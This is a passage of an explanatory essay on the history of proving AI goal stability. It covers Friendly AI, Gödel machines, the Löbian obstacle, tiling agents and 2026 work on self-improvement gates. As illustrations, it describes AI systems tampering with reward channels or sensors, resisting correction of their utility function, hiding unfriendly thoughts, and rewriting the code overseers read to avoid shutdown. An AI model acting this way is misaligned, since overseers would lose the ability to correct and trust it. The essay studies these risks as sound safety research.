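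The bugs were in pieces of software only a few hundred lines long each, a tiny part of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. Fonseca and colleagues therefore knew where to test, and they built tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no bugs in the protocols, which is impressive because mature systems without proofs have many and the team looked for them specifically. But three research prototypes are a small sample, and the team may have missed some bugs.

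### An AGI with verified code

If engineers built a logic-based AGI and verified its code as thoroughly as seL4's, the record suggests that the verified part would have very few bugs. They could be confident that the inference engine derived only what followed from the knowledge base, and that an intruder could not use an ordinary programming error to take control of it. This would be valuable, but the knowledge base could still be wrong and the goal badly chosen.

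The links that remained open would also matter more for an AGI than they do for seL4. A kernel works almost entirely inside the computer, where people can describe memory and permissions precisely, but an AGI would act in the outside world. Its safety would therefore depend much more on the kind of model that left out the moon. Nobody has a formal specification of "does no serious harm" to prove an AGI's code against. Researchers have since tried to prove narrower properties of an agent's choices given its beliefs, and they have proposed guarantees that include an explicit model of the world.

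A general planner might also be more likely than a valve controller to violate its designers' assumptions. The controller has two commands and does not search for others. An AGI that searched for plans as widely as EURISKO searched for fleets could bring about situations in which the premises of its safety proof were false. This is an extrapolation, since none of the verified systems described here made its own plans.

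A proof covers one version of a program. A proof about XCON's answers would have needed constant revision because the program's rules changed so often, though a proof about the inference engine alone would still hold after any change to the knowledge base. If the AGI could rewrite the engine, its designers would have to verify every new version, or prove in advance that the system would adopt only versions that kept the desired property. AI can now write many such proofs at far lower cost than people can, but someone still has to specify the property to be proved.

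## The Friendly AI plan for readable and provably stable goals, 2001 to 2013

Friendly AI was a plan for an AI that would have the goal of benefiting people and would keep that goal however often it rewrote itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), developed the plan in a series of texts starting in 2001. He expected that an AI able to improve its own code could become far more intelligent than people so quickly that nobody would have time to check each new version.

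The plan's texts claim less about logic than people often assume when they remember the plan as old-fashioned symbolic AI with a safety proof attached. The emphasis on proof came only after the first text.

### Subgoals with no value of their own

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, separated supergoals, which an AI values for themselves, from subgoals, which it values only because it predicts that they will lead to a supergoal. In his numerical example, doing A scores 23.75 and not doing it scores 8.94, so A's value is the difference, 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A has a value of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If one of A's expected results then becomes less desirable and the score for doing A drops to 19, A's value falls to 10.06 and E's falls to 8.35 without anyone having to edit E.

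Unlike EURISKO's rule H59, a subgoal in Yudkowsky's design has no score of its own to inflate, because it has value only while the AI expects it to help achieve a supergoal. A person who could read the goals could trace each subgoal's value back to a supergoal, but this wouldn't show whether the AI's predictions were right. For example, an AI that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

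Yudkowsky thought that writing down the right supergoals was the smaller part of the work. He distinguished three problems: getting the AI to make a particular decision well (content), enabling it to learn what is friendly (acquisition), and making it want to learn this (structure). Any capable AI would need to be good at learning, so he considered structure the problem unique to Friendly AI. He saw no value in long lists of prohibitions. He thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes, so he wanted an AI that would see those mistakes as something to correct.

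Yudkowsky also did not rely on people being able to read the AI's thoughts. He drew up a list of cautious assumptions for AI, much as an engineer designing a bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic. One was that the AI's thinking would be opaque and that it would probably succeed if it tried to hide unfriendly thoughts. He listed "human-observable cognition" among the things a careful designer should not count on.

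### Keeping a goal and choosing one

Three years later, the plan centred on an invariant, a property of the goal system that would stay the same through every rewrite. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) separated the problem of keeping an invariant from the problem of choosing one. He called keeping it "relatively straightforward" in theory. He thought it was harder to choose something good to aim at, and hardest to find a framework for invariants that would not kill everyone by default. An AI could keep its invariant perfectly and still cause a disaster. If it was built to maximise presses of a reward button, it might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward, and if it was trained to make people smile, it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

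Stability makes such mistakes worse. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI maximising a fixed utility function will not let anyone tamper with that function, so if the programmers got it wrong, they could not fix it later. He proposed making the invariant refer back to people.

He illustrated this with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to everyone. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agreed.

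This was a proposal for a specification, with no formula or code. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who tried to write the extrapolation as an ordinary program would fail hopelessly. Programmers would have to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent, and the AI would rely on detailed models of human minds. It would track how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes were, how far they contradicted one another, and how hard they would be to explain to the person's present self. If the uncertainty became too great, a young Friendly AI was to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

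The sentence that defines coherent extrapolated volition is readable, but it can't be used to predict what the AI will do. Yudkowsky partly intended this. He expected the result to shock people today, much as the America of 2000 would have shocked Americans in 1800, and he did not want the programmers to dictate it. He considered a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no. He also liked the idea of a world run by a few background rules that everyone could learn and understand, but he left it out of the starting specification because it was a guess and would add complexity.

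### The four problems of 2005

In January 2005, Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, defined friendliness, in the technical sense, as an invariant that people can prove a self-improving AI obeys. He divided the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible.
2. Given one of these invariants, design an AI that proves that it will follow it.
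3. Find a reliable procedure for turning a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

He was clear that the first two would achieve little alone. Suppose someone proved that an AI would always maximise its "reward channel", meaning a green button attached to the machine. The AI might rewire itself so that the reward channel became an internal counter it could increase at will. If the counter still fitted the formal definition, the theorem would be true but useless. The proof about the gas-tank controller had the same weakness.

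For the third problem, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to examine the whole process that had created it, including the fallible people who wrote the specification, and report anything a person would call a mistake. He hoped for perhaps 90% confidence at this stage, far less than for the proofs about code. But the AI would already need to understand what people would call a mistake, and its programmers might have got that wrong too. He wanted to apply the procedure to itself as a check, and wrote that he was still trying to figure this part out.

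### A billion rewrites

Yudkowsky wanted proof because small risks accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent chance p of damaging the goal, the chance of damage within n rewrites is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance of damage per rewrite | Chance of damage within a billion rewrites |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Practically certain |
| 1 in a billion | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 1% |

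Testing cannot easily establish failure rates this low. If a kind of rewrite goes well in all N independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100 billion, they would need about 300 billion trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to rewrites like those tested, and an AI growing more intelligent would presumably attempt new kinds.

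Proof could help because it makes the risks of separate rewrites depend on one another. Suppose the AI accepts a rewrite only with a proof that its goal will survive, and every proof uses the same premises and checker. A 1% chance that the premises or checker are faulty then adds about 1% to the total risk, whether the AI makes one rewrite or a billion. Hardware faults still occur independently, so Yudkowsky wanted designers to include them in the calculation and to require that no single flipped bit could destroy the system.

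The 63% figure depends on the risks being independent and constant. If the first rewrite has a 1% chance of causing damage and the chance falls tenfold with each later rewrite, the total risk stays below 1.2%, even without proof. An AI that got better at checking its own work might follow this pattern. Or it might take risks only when it expected to learn enough to reduce later ones. The calculation doesn't rule out either possibility, but a designer who relied on one would need a reason to believe the AI would behave that way.

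In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) used chip design to argue that proof was feasible. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove parts of the design correct beforehand. A formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten, but people miss errors in long proofs, and the theorem provers of the time could not find them alone because there were too many possible steps to search. The engineers therefore chose the intermediate results, a prover filled in the steps between them, and a simple program checked the whole proof. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI changing its own code might both invent large designs, as people do, and verify them as reliably as a machine. This part of his argument has held up well, because AI systems can now find long proofs and write them in a form that a machine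 can check.

The comparison works because a chip, unlike the outside world, is almost perfectly deterministic. The plan did not promise proofs about the outside world. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues compared the guarantee they wanted with what someone could learn by inspecting Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Inspection could not establish that Deep Blue would win, but it might show that the program searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Similarly, they hoped to guarantee what an AI was trying to do, given what it knew. The AI could recover from a failed tactic by updating its beliefs and trying another, but it might have to make a million changes to its own code without a single catastrophic one.

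They also thought that most goals would be stable if the AI could foresee the effects of changes to itself. Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, and an AI would have a similar reason to refuse a rewrite that changed its goal. But Löb's theorem, a result in logic, made this hard to prove for a system that reasons about its own proofs.

### Did the plan assume symbolic AI?

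The diagrams in *Creating Friendly AI* look like symbolic AI, with labelled boxes for goals and arrows for predictions. Yudkowsky told readers not to worry about this "classical-AI look". A box labelled "Goal B" might stand for a tangle of memories and abstracted experiences rather than a single data structure. He wrote that the diagram relates to the AI's thoughts as a flowchart relates to a programmer's mind.

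Yudkowsky's other writing supports this. In *Classical AI vs. connectionism* (1998), he described two camps, one that treated symbols as the basic units of thought and another that denied anyone could program intelligence explicitly. His own theory, set out in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), belonged to neither camp. It described a mind as many specialised, interdependent processes, organised in five levels from code up through the senses, concepts and thoughts to deliberation.

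Yudkowsky criticised Cyc and semantic networks (diagrams of named concepts joined by labelled links) for years. In a November 2008 essay he called the facts in such systems "suggestively named LISP tokens", because the meaning of a statement such as "Socrates is human" came from whoever had typed it. He did not think old-style symbolic AI would produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon. He thought neural networks were, if anything, easier to analyse, since more of the actual thinking happened on the chip, where people could look at it. In a post rerunning *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, MinibearRex (2012) summarises the essay's point that logical and connectionist AI are just two of many possible designs. A colleague at MIRI later recalled that Yudkowsky had not foreseen how important neural networks would become, and had expected some third approach to master the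 board game Go.

The common story is wrong about how the AI would store its knowledge. It is closer to the truth about the AI's goal and its procedure for choosing actions, which had to be explicit enough for someone to state a theorem about them.

We could replace the five statements in the greenhouse program with a trained network that predicts how likely the soil is to be wet at a given valve setting, and keep the utility function and a few lines of code that choose the setting with the highest expected utility. We could then prove that those lines choose correctly according to the network's predictions without understanding anything inside the network.

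But the utility function has to refer to wet soil, and the only "wet soil" available to the program is one of the network's outputs. If that output actually predicts the moisture sensor's reading, a sufficiently inventive program will pour water on the sensor, and the proof about its choices will still hold. So the plan could allow a large body of unreadable knowledge, as long as somebody knew what the part used in the goal referred to. That is easier than reading all of Cyc, but it might not be much easier for a goal such as humanity's extrapolated volition.

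### Goertzel's fixed core

Ben Goertzel, who led the AGI project OpenCog, thought the institute was making goal preservation harder than it had to be. Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, proposed to leave a few basic parts of the AI unchangeable and let it rewrite the rest. An evaluator outside the AI would score possible futures against the goal. Inside, a fixed program would search for better ways to predict, to search and to act, and would test each new predictor on records of the past. The goal would include keeping this arrangement. (The name came from a Chinese friend, who said that what the AI needed was a traditional Chinese parent to keep nagging it about its original goals.)

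Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep its goal, provided that the evaluator worked as intended and nobody interfered with the hardware. He had started a proof but did not publish one. He thought the really hard problem was the evaluator, which would have to adjust the details of the goal as the world changed while preserving its spirit.

The two men disagreed less than this suggests, since in 2004 Yudkowsky had also rated keeping an invariant as the easiest part. Goertzel added the idea of giving up some self-modification to make the theorem easier to prove. Lenat had also limited self-modification, by putting a small part of EURISKO's code beyond the program's reach. The trade seems sensible, but the two conditions are demanding. An AI that acts in the world might find ways to influence the evaluator or the hardware, and a predictor that did well on past records could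 fail in situations the AI created.

### Better odds of a weaker guarantee

In January 2013, Kaj Sotala and a co-author questioned in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* whether the institute should rely so heavily on proof. They used illustrative numbers to compare a 10% chance of complete safety with a 40% chance of a measure that was 40% safe. Multiplied out, the first gives a 10% chance of a safe result and the second gives 16%. They also expected other teams to build a messy AGI first, because those teams would not have to wait for a theory. They thought even the institute's own AGI would need shortcuts that its theory did not cover, so it would not be provably friendly. They wanted work on the theory to continue alongside work on imperfect safeguards for imperfect systems.

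Yudkowsky replied below the post that nobody was aiming at perfect safety. He made the argument about a billion modifications and said that people gave an informal safeguard a 40% chance of success only because they had not thought it through. He thought the true chance was zero for the proposals he had seen, and if he was right, the 16% also becomes zero.

His argument is strong if an AI will rewrite itself a billion times without anyone stepping in. Sotala and his co-author accepted that informal measures would probably fail in that case, but doubted that such rapid self-improvement would follow soon after the first AGI. Neither side could show whether it would. If progress was slower, people could use imperfect safeguards while they worked on better ones, and even a proof that took decades might arrive in time.

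Others in the discussion doubted that the proof itself would be reliable. A research assistant in cryptography recalled a theorem from a major journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. Another commenter argued for several layers of protection, so that one error would not be fatal. Yudkowsky accepted tripwires as a fallback. These were pieces of code that would suspend the AI at some sign of failure. He added that a self-modifying AI would keep a tripwire only if its goals gave it a reason to, so the designer would first have to solve part of the original problem.

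### Loosemore's brittle design

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued, in essays from 2012 to 2014, that the disasters people feared could happen only with one implausible kind of AI. Suppose programmers tell an AI to make people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, knowing that people object and that its programmers never meant this. To go ahead, Loosemore thought, it would have to treat its conclusion as infallible despite everything else it knew. An AI that reasoned so badly would make equally absurd mistakes elsewhere and never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. He preferred a design in which many weak constraints jointly shape each decision, so that no single faulty constraint can determine the outcome.

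The usual reply relies on the difference between acquisition and structure. The AI may have learned exactly what its programmers meant but still choose its plans by a rule that ignores it. Such an AI has made no mistake in reasoning, so there is no reason to expect it to fail at engineering or persuasion.

Loosemore was right that such a disaster is easiest to imagine when one explicit rule has the final say. The Friendly AI plan put the goal in one place so that it would be possible to state the goal and prove the AI would keep it, but an error there would affect everything the AI did. Spreading the goal over thousands of weak constraints might make a single error less harmful, but it would also make the goal much harder to read or prove anything about. Nobody had built a general AI of either kind, so there was no direct test. EURISKO offers a little evidence that a looser design is not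 enough to make an AI safe, since it had many heuristics and no supergoal, and H59 still reached the top.

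## Attempts to prove that a self-modifying reasoner keeps its goals, 2003 to 2026

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that keeping a goal through every rewrite would be easier than choosing a good goal. But when he and others tried to prove that a goal survives such rewrites, they found that an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving even an exact copy of itself.

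### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with a problem solver, which acts in the world, perhaps badly, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms, statements it takes as given. For a greenhouse they might include these:

| Kind of axiom | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | After an ordinary instruction, the processor moves on to the next one |
| Reward | Each hour of wet soil earns 3 points, and each calculation has a small cost |
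| Environment | Opening the valve for ten minutes wets the soil with probability 0.9 |
| Uncertainty | The rules of arithmetic and probability |
| Initial state | The machine's own starting code |
| Utility | The goal is the highest expected total reward before shutdown |

The searcher looks for a "switch program" together with a proof of this target theorem:

utility of running the switch program now > utility of continuing to search

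When it finds both, the machine runs the switch program, which can overwrite any of the software, including the searcher. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the original solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, although repeatedly pressing a lever would earn the maximum reward. A short proof shows that the machine should skip the set-up and start pressing.

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any rewrite the machine makes this way is globally optimal, by which he means better than waiting for the searcher to find another. This is because the option of continuing to search already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later. If a rewrite worth 10 today would prevent one worth 50 tomorrow, the target theorem for today's rewrite is false, and a machine with true axioms can't prove it.

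The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. For a rewrite to be good in reality, they also have to be true. If the hose has split, the environment axiom in the table is false, and the machine may prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine keeps its utility function. The machine judges each rewrite by its current utility function, so it could replace that function if it proved that doing so would score higher.

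Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Finding the proofs could also take a very long time. His searcher tries programs that write proofs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. In a language of 30 instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets about 1/30^20 of the time, so the search could take about 3.5 × 10^29 times as long as running that program directly. Schmidhuber called the search optimal because this factor stays the same however hard the problem is. He hoped that the machine would use early proofs to speed up its own searcher.

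Each proof also has to account for later rewrites. If the new software will also make rewrites based on proofs, the machine needs some reason to expect those proofs to lead to good results.

### Löb's theorem

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a simpler setting, without probabilities. An agent has a goal G, for example that a gas tank never bursts. It reasons in a theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes basic arithmetic, and follows one rule:

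do action b only if T proves "if I do b, then G"

Suppose the agent could build a successor with the same goal, theory and rule, but a faster computer. To approve this, it has to prove in T that building the successor leads to G. It might reason as follows:

1. From the successor's code, the successor will do b only if T proves "if b, then G".
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does, G will hold.

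The agent has to prove the second step inside T, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this, even though the agent already relies on T for everything it does. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it already proves. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) takes this to mean that a proof system can show its own proofs of a statement to be reliable only when it already proves that statement.

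No consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and Löb's theorem follows from it in a few lines. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and let U be T with "not φ" added as an axiom. Since U includes "not φ", it proves that T does not prove φ. U also proves that if T does not prove φ, then adding "not φ" to T causes no contradiction. U therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem U is inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to T produces a contradiction, T proves φ.

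The agent can therefore take the second step only for actions it has itself already proved safe. If T allowed the step for every statement, T would prove every statement, including that it is safe to open the valve at any pressure. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

The difficulty also affects common logics for describing what an agent knows and believes. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of them become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning, and proposes two replacements that avoid this.

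### A tower of three theories

An agent can trust a theory weaker than its own. Let T0 be arithmetic together with the agent's axioms about tanks and valves. T1 adds to T0, for every statement φ, the axiom "if T0 proves φ, then φ". T2 extends T1 in the same way, and T3 extends T2. If T0 is true of the world, so are the others. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because each theory asserts only that what the theories below it prove is true.

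| Agent | Theory it reasons in | Strongest successor it can approve by this argument |
|---|---|---|
| Original | T3 | One that reasons in T2 |
| First successor | T2 | One that reasons in T1 |
| Second successor | T1 | One that reasons in T0 |
| Third successor | T0 | None that acts on its own proofs in T0 |

The three added levels allow three generations of successors. The last successor can still run the tank, because T0 contains all the original's ordinary mathematics and engineering, but that successor cannot approve a replacement of the same kind.

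A designer who expected a billion rewrites could start with a billion levels, because all the new axioms follow one pattern. Logicians can define theories above all the finite levels, but the chain still ends. An agent at the first infinite level can choose a successor at any finite level, and each later successor must be at a lower level than the one before. Each generation also has to reject some of the reasoning its predecessor accepted, which is odd because it is probably more intelligent than its predecessor.

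### Successors that nobody can predict

Löb's theorem does not rule out the agent proving that every action its successor might take is safe. This may be easy for a controller with two commands. But people build a more intelligent successor to find plans they cannot find themselves, and an agent that could work out all of the successor's choices beforehand would hardly need it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent approve its successor based on general facts about how the successor reasons, without predicting what the successor will do. They named the principle after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had argued that authors cannot write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than themselves. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the everyday example of a person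 who plans to some level of detail and trusts their future self to work out the rest.

### Ways around the obstacle

One way is to let the successor think but not act. The successor searches for a plan and hands over a proof that the plan is safe, and the original agent checks each step and carries out the plan itself. The agent does not need to trust the successor, because checking the proof establishes in the agent's own theory that the plan is safe. This can save a lot of work, since checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) compares such an arrangement to restricting which parts of its code a machine can rewrite. Lenat and Goertzel also wanted to protect a small core. But the original agent can never improve its own checker, and it has to stay present to check every action, so it could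 not send an independent probe to another star.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions in which every agent acts independently, can prove that it should activate the next, and never falls below a chosen level of mathematical strength. In one, each agent's trust in the next depends on a condition about a number n, for example that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. A computer can check the condition for any particular n, so each agent can meet its own. The chain of trust does not lead to a contradiction, because the agents' theories cannot prove the condition for all n at once.

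In the other construction, a symbol κ stands for the number of levels of trust that remain. Each successor has one fewer, but κ's value can stay unspecified, so every generation can use the same code. The drawback is that the agent's conclusions depend on some levels remaining.

These proofs show that chains of successors are possible, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. Their extension to uncertain environments was crude by their own account, and they had no satisfactory rule for agents that weigh probabilities. *Embedded Agency* adds that the results cover only limited kinds of agent, such as "satisficers", which accept any plan that is good enough.

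An agent that trusts its future self too easily runs into another problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose it has to test the tank's relief valve once, on any day it likes. If it trusts its future self to meet the goal, leaving the test until tomorrow looks as good as doing it today. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever tests the valve. No agent contradicts itself, but each relies on the false belief that a later one will do the test. A satisfactory theory has to allow enough trust to delegate a task, but not so much that the task can be put off forever.

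### Degrees of belief

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent could be 99.9% confident in its own reasoning without claiming to have proved it sound. Paul Christiano and colleagues found a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if it tolerates tiny errors, but no computer could run their method.

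Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is a method for handling uncertainty about mathematics, and a computer could in principle run it. In ordinary probability theory, a rational agent has to give probability 0 or 1 to the claim that the googolth decimal digit of π is 7, because the axioms of arithmetic already determine the digit. An agent with a limited computer would do better to assign about 10% until it can calculate the digit.

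The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. But finding those bets may require knowing every consequence of every axiom. Logical induction requires only that no reasonably simple and fast betting strategy can keep making money from the agent's beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that many useful properties follow, including a kind of trust in the agent's own later beliefs.

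This gives up certainty, and the guarantees apply in the long run. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the remaining problems. The system's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is dangerous if it has to make an important decision early. At any time it has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a full description of its current beliefs is longer than any of those statements, so it has trouble reasoning about itself as a whole. The approach is also a theory of belief, and attempts to combine it with a suitable decision theory had not produced a proof that an agent would keep its goals.

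### MIRI's case and Dewey's doubts

MIRI defended this research as a search for problems that people could not solve even if the task were much easier, not by predicting that people would build agents that act only on proofs. For example, no one knew how to program a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Researchers knew how to search through all possible programs for ones that predict the computer's observations. But those programs would be opaque, and the computer would have no way to find where they represented carbon atoms and count the diamonds. It would need a model of the world that it could read itself, whether or not people could.

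MIRI compared its work to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of a program that could play perfect chess. No computer could run through all the moves, but the description gave later programmers the idea of a game tree and a way to search it. MIRI thought testing would not be enough for a system more intelligent than people. It cited a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search found a circuit that picked up a nearby computer's signal by radio. Tests on a simulated board that left out radio signals would not have revealed the problem.

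Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of MIRI. In 2017 he published an assessment of this research, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". He agreed that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could cause a catastrophe. But he knew of no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He also expected the first advanced systems to be hard to describe in MIRI's terms.

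Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of the papers. Some reviewers were impressed by one paper, in which Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a form of reflection into an existing theorem prover, but overall the reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Dewey thought that if the research matured and little other safety work was done, there was about a 20% chance it would significantly help people build aligned AI. He lowered this to 10% because he found it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He still wanted MIRI to continue at about its current size, since few others would do the work and a 10% chance was worth some funding.

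Soares replied that he did not expect an AGI's code to be free of bugs or literally proved safe. He worried about early design choices that seem small but are hard to undo. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That decision was still causing security holes decades later.

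Dewey was right about which systems would come first. The strongest AI systems today are trained networks, and nobody builds them by writing down a theory T and a rule for acting on its proofs. That is weaker evidence about whether MIRI was right that people need a theory of reasoning to make such systems safe. Dewey's numbers were also rough judgements about research that had barely started.

### Agents that have no reason to change

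Demski and colleagues took up the problem again, this time for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning about its present situation.

Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy (its response to every possible observation) at once. If the agent's results depend only on what it does, then for any policy that involves rewriting itself, there is another that produces the same behavior without the rewriting and scores the same. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof is short, but it covers only an agent that never has to trust a later self, because it has chosen all its responses in advance.

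A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, and it can end up with less than it could have had. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button, loses its memory of that choice, and then has to press one again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red with probability 0.8, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. So it presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10, which gives an agent like this a good reason to rewrite itself.

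Demski and colleagues had to rule out such cases by assumption to prove that the second kind of agent does not prefer to rewrite itself. They also assumed that each rewrite changes only one response. Their most demanding assumption was that the agent knows exactly how good its future choice will be without knowing what it will choose. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption and shows that if the agent's estimate is off by some amount, a rewrite can look better to the agent by that same amount.

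The theorems also allow an agent that does not strictly prefer a rewrite to be indifferent to it, but a designer would want the agent to refuse.

The assumption that an agent's results depend only on its behaviour, which Demski and colleagues call fairness, is hard to reconcile with readable AI. They give the example of an unfair situation that punishes agents for being written in C++ rather than Python. If overseers read an agent's goals and shut it down because of what they find, its results also depend on its code. The agent might then have a reason to rewrite the code they read.

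### Safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title. The result depends heavily on what they mean by them:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It can always answer "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

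In the simplest version of the proof, a system A always gives an answer when someone asks whether a program will finish. One can write a program that runs A on the program's own code. The program loops forever if A answers that it will finish, and stops at once otherwise.

If A claimed that the program would finish, the claim would be false. A safe system never makes a false claim, so A does not make this one, and the program finishes. A human who assumes that A is safe can solve the problem by following this short proof, but A can never give the answer.

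The human's proof assumes that A is safe, which A cannot assume about itself in the same way. A could correctly say "if I am safe, this program finishes", but it could not leave out the condition. This is close to the Löbian obstacle, and it applies to people too. If the program instead asked a mathematician, and looped only if she said that it would finish, everyone who was sure she never made false claims could see that it would finish, but she could not say so without being wrong. The proof therefore doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

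Their definition of AGI is also very demanding, and they suggest that readers may prefer to call it superintelligence. A system that did nearly all human intellectual work, and failed only on puzzles about its own answers, would be an AGI by most definitions but not by theirs. Their definition of safety does not cover what people usually fear, since a system that never made a false claim about a program could still help someone build a weapon.

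Weakening the definitions a little does not remove the problem. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that gives probabilities and only has to be right to within 0.25. If it always answers in finite time, there is a program that provably finishes with probability at least 0.99, yet the system has to abstain on it. In another version, the question is whether a program finishes within a fixed number of steps. A safe system that stops a little before that limit must answer "don't know", but one that runs past the limit can answer correctly, because the program will have run out of steps while waiting for the system's answer.

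The theorem rules out a logic-based AGI that is both known to be infallible and able to answer every question that people can, but it allows a useful one that reports it cannot answer some questions about itself.

### Checking rewrites automatically

Work in 2026 has returned to the question of which rewrites a system should accept, now mostly for language models. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies an automatic gate that must always accept or reject a proposed new version of a system. It proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof uses a new version that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Hiding the gate's code makes this version harder to write but does not make the gate correct.

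A gate can avoid ever accepting a bad version if it is allowed to reject good ones. The Gödel machine does this by accepting a new version only with a proof. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements, but they don't show how many of those anyone would want.

If the gate only has to judge what a program does within a time limit, it can simply run the program and see. But then a series of correct decisions can make the system worse. In a version of their example with six tasks, the system at first solves all six but takes too long for the gate to notice. Each new version solves one more task within the limit and fails another:

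| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly to count | Failed | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First rewrite | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Second rewrite | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third rewrite | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts every rewrite because the score it checks has gone up, even though the number of tasks solved falls by half. This happens without anyone trying to exploit the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest retesting periodically with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

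*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification and proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next rewrite of itself. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This conclusion is too strong if it means that designers cannot build a changing system with one permanent property. They could put the tank controller's rule in a protected core like Goertzel's, and it would hold for as long as the protection worked. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such shields and regards them as a sacrifice of generality, but for many purposes that sacrifice would be worth making.

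Other researchers have given up exact guarantees. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that people must recheck their guarantees whenever the system revises the mechanism that chooses its rewrites. No one yet knows how well the guarantees would last over a long series of such revisions.

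### Keeping the wrong goal

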